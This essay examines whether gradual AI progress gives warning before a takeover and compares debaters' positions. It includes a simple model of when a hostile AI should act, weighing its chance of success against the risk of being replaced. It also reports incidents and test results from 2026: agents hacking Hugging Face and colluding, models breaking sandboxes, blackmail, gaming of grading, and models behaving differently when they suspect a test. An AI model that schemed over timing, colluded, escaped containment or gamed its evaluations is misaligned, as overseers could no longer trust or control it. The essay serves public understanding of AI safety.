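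Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, also argued that continuous progress would give people more than one chance, even if it were fast. She thought the book relied on a sudden leap in ability but barely defended that assumption. She also pointed to problems that developers had largely fixed. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot calling itself Sydney became notorious for a jealous rage at a journalist, but by 2025 such open hostility was extremely rare. Kraus, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), likewise found no clear reason to expect a sharp divide between AI weak enough to study safely and AI past the point of no return.

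Yudkowsky replied to Barak that continuous progress "does not change the need to generalize". Even if AI improves smoothly, he argued, people still go from systems whose failures they can learn from to systems whose failures kill them. A colleague compared this to a ruler who gives his general one new soldier a day. Eventually the army is large enough for a coup, and the general's earlier loyalty does not reliably predict what he will do then. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their predictions are about "endpoints, not pathways".

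Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute, defended the book against Collier's review. He agreed that slow progress would help and that research on present systems is useful, but argued that this would not be enough. If engineers had time for only one attempt to deflect an asteroid, everything they had learned from earlier spacecraft would be relevant, but they would still have to succeed the first time. Similarly, people would learn something from a weak AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience of one strong enough to succeed.

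Collier replied that the book is meant to show that disaster is certain, and that she would have agreed with a book arguing that the risk was unacceptably high. Harms then accepted that the book does not prove that disaster is certain. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how much people can learn from weaker systems.

There may well be a point after which failure is fatal, but methods that worked before that point won't necessarily stop working after it. As one critic of Yudkowsky pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But *Challenger*'s joints failed in colder weather than any earlier flight had faced. The main question is whether the last AI systems that people can safely test will resemble the first ones they can't in the ways that affect whether a system attacks.

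Strong AI systems may have similar designs and training to earlier, weaker ones, but they will have a realistic chance of taking over. An AI that behaves well because it cares about people should act much the same once it has that chance, while one that behaves well because it would otherwise be caught could act very differently. Observing an AI's behaviour while it is weak may not be enough to tell which kind it is.

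More than one generation of AI systems is also likely to be dangerous. If each new generation had a 2% chance of being hostile and taking over, the chance of at least one takeover in 30 generations would be about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). Gradual progress gives developers more opportunities to learn, but they must also prevent a takeover in every generation.

### How long would a hostile AI wait?

Barak's warnings would come only if hostile AIs acted too early. A simple model shows when they might. Suppose an AI cares only about taking over, and its chance of success, p, rises by one percentage point a week. Each week there is also a chance r that its developers replace it with a model that has different goals. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability p. If it waits a week and then acts, it succeeds with probability

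(1 − r)(p + 0.01)

So it does better to wait for as long as p is below 0.01(1 − r)/r.

| Chance of replacement each week | Chance of success at which it stops waiting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 9% |

If developers replace their models often, a hostile AI has to act while it will probably fail, and the failed attempt would warn people. It can wait until it is almost sure to win if developers rarely replace their models, or if its successors share its goals, because it then loses nothing by being replaced. Barak thinks a model is unlikely to hide its aims for the benefit of a later one. It is therefore important to find out whether successive models share hidden goals, especially because developers sometimes train new models on text that older ones produced.

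The model assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly. An overconfident AI would act sooner and fail more often, which supports Barak's view. But waiting for an attempt as a warning would be very dangerous if the attempt had a 49% chance of success.

### Could any evidence count against the argument?

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the company Mechanize, say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to this friendly behaviour because developers trained the AI to produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could discount anyone's friendly behaviour in a similar way. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be trying to poison people, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

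The cookie example works because people have long experience of co-workers, very few of whom are poisoners. They have no such experience of AIs that could take over the world, so they have to base the starting probability on something else. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them with a taste for ice cream. They think training will likewise give AIs goals that nobody intended.

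Barnett and colleagues have a stronger objection to this analogy. Evolution could shape human motives only through genes, whereas training directly adjusts all the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. They expect this to give developers much closer control, just as children raised to think lending at interest is wrong usually come to believe it.

The lack of visible plots is weaker evidence of safety than some suggest, because a patient AI wouldn't reveal one. Nobody can safely test the whole takeover argument, but people can test parts of it by checking whether training produces unintended goals, whether models behave differently when given signs that nobody is watching, and whether they get better at recognising tests.

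Yudkowsky and Soares cite failures of existing models, including blackmail in an experiment, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human faults, not the alien ones that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would predict. A reader of their essay pointed out that this isn't very reassuring, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

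The charge of unfalsifiability is partly justified. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs might never do anything unambiguously alarming while they are too weak to be dangerous, but also that AIs may try to escape with growing skill while people stop treating it as news. A record with no alarming incidents and a growing series of failures would both fit these statements, so neither would do much to confirm or refute them. Yudkowsky and Soares also give no date, writing that AI could become truly dangerous in six months, or that the field could stall for years first.

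Collier calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She notes that in 2006 Yudkowsky thought programmers would write AIs by hand and expected those AIs to have uncontrollable goals, and that he now argues for the same conclusion on the grounds that developers grow AIs through training. The conclusion could be right both times, but if so, the way developers build AIs can't be the main reason for it.

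Gradualism is similarly hard to test. Gradualists can interpret small failures as evidence that alignment is working and growing failures as the warnings they expected. A catastrophe with no smaller failures before it would refute gradualism, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

### What would change their minds

Some of the people in this debate have described evidence that would affect their views.

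- Barak would move towards Yudkowsky and Soares if AI systems crossed a threshold and began to behave in a completely strategic way. He would also do so if researchers found a way to reach any level of intelligence without more computing power.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would expect people to have several chances to learn if AIs repeatedly schemed against their developers and got caught before any could succeed. He gave the example of an AI that took over its company's data centre.
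- Another participant, who was pessimistic, asked for models that almost never failed safety tests within their abilities, or for a full understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. Either would change this person's expectations, though probably not their overall view.
- Barnett and colleagues want specific evidence of hidden hostile motives, and a theory that makes testable predictions about existing systems.
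- Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they think AI researchers lack.

### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 partly met some of these conditions. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

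Anthropic described four other cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

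These incidents are evidence against the view that existing methods make AI reliably safe. They also suggest that the agents were not waiting for a chance to take over, since an AI doing that would have little reason to attract attention by attacking a well-known company over a test score. But they can't rule out that other models, or later ones, would wait.

The incidents do less to settle the argument between Barak and Yudkowsky. Barak had predicted accidents and harm well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares had allowed for a series of escape attempts, but also for no clear warning at all. The incidents fit Barak's prediction somewhat better, because he had committed himself more firmly to visible failures. Barnett and colleagues also deserve some credit, since they had named cheating for reward as one of the most plausible future risks, but they had less reason to expect so many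 agents to cooperate in breaking out.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that hundreds of AI agents can work together against their instructions, which weakens the hope that many AIs will keep each other in check. Kraus, for example, had suggested that billions of capable agents might make it harder for any one system to take over. The attack doesn't show that agents would work together to seize power. It also wasn't the kind of failed takeover that Kokotajlo described, because the agents seem to have wanted information about the test rather than control of the company.

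In Anthropic's cases, models that had reason to think they were in a simulation behaved in ways that would be wrong in the real world, whereas the usual concern is that an AI will behave well when it suspects a test. So a model that can't tell tests from reality is dangerous even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Do visible failures get fixed?

The gradualist reply depends on people correcting the failures they see, and there is some evidence that they do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around its models. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the permitted area in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2.

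However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. In a different set of tests, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that an early version considered this possibility in 96% of cases. Suppose a model suspected a test 92% of the time and never misbehaved when it did, but still misbehaved in 39% of the other cases. Testers would measure a failure rate of only 3.1% (0.08 × 39%), even though the model behaved no better when it thought nobody was testing it.

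There is no evidence that this happened. Opus 5.5 had almost the same failure rate although it said less often that it suspected a test, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. Researchers could compare cases in which the same model did and did not mention a test, and could make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. They would also need to check for suspicion that the model didn't express.

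When developers fix the failures that tests detect, a larger share of the remaining failures may be hidden. Suppose a model has 100 harmful tendencies, 80 of which show up in tests, and its developers remove 76 of those 80 but none of the other 20. Measured failures fall by 95%, while the real total falls by 76%, from 100 to 24. The tests now miss 20 of the remaining 24 tendencies, compared with 20 of the original 100. If the developers rely only on measured failures to decide when to give the model more power, they will be overconfident.

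Someone can expect AI to develop gradually and still fear a takeover. Paul Christiano had long argued that development would be gradual, and Yudkowsky (2021) quotes him explaining that the main disagreement over its speed was about what would happen before superintelligence, not after it. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

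The agents that broke into Hugging Face to find out how their test was scored are an example of what worries him, though not of a takeover. He gives a date for his warning, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, but describes the chance of a takeover only as "high risk", without a number. If he meant 50% and was right, there would still be an even chance of reaching November 2029 without a takeover.
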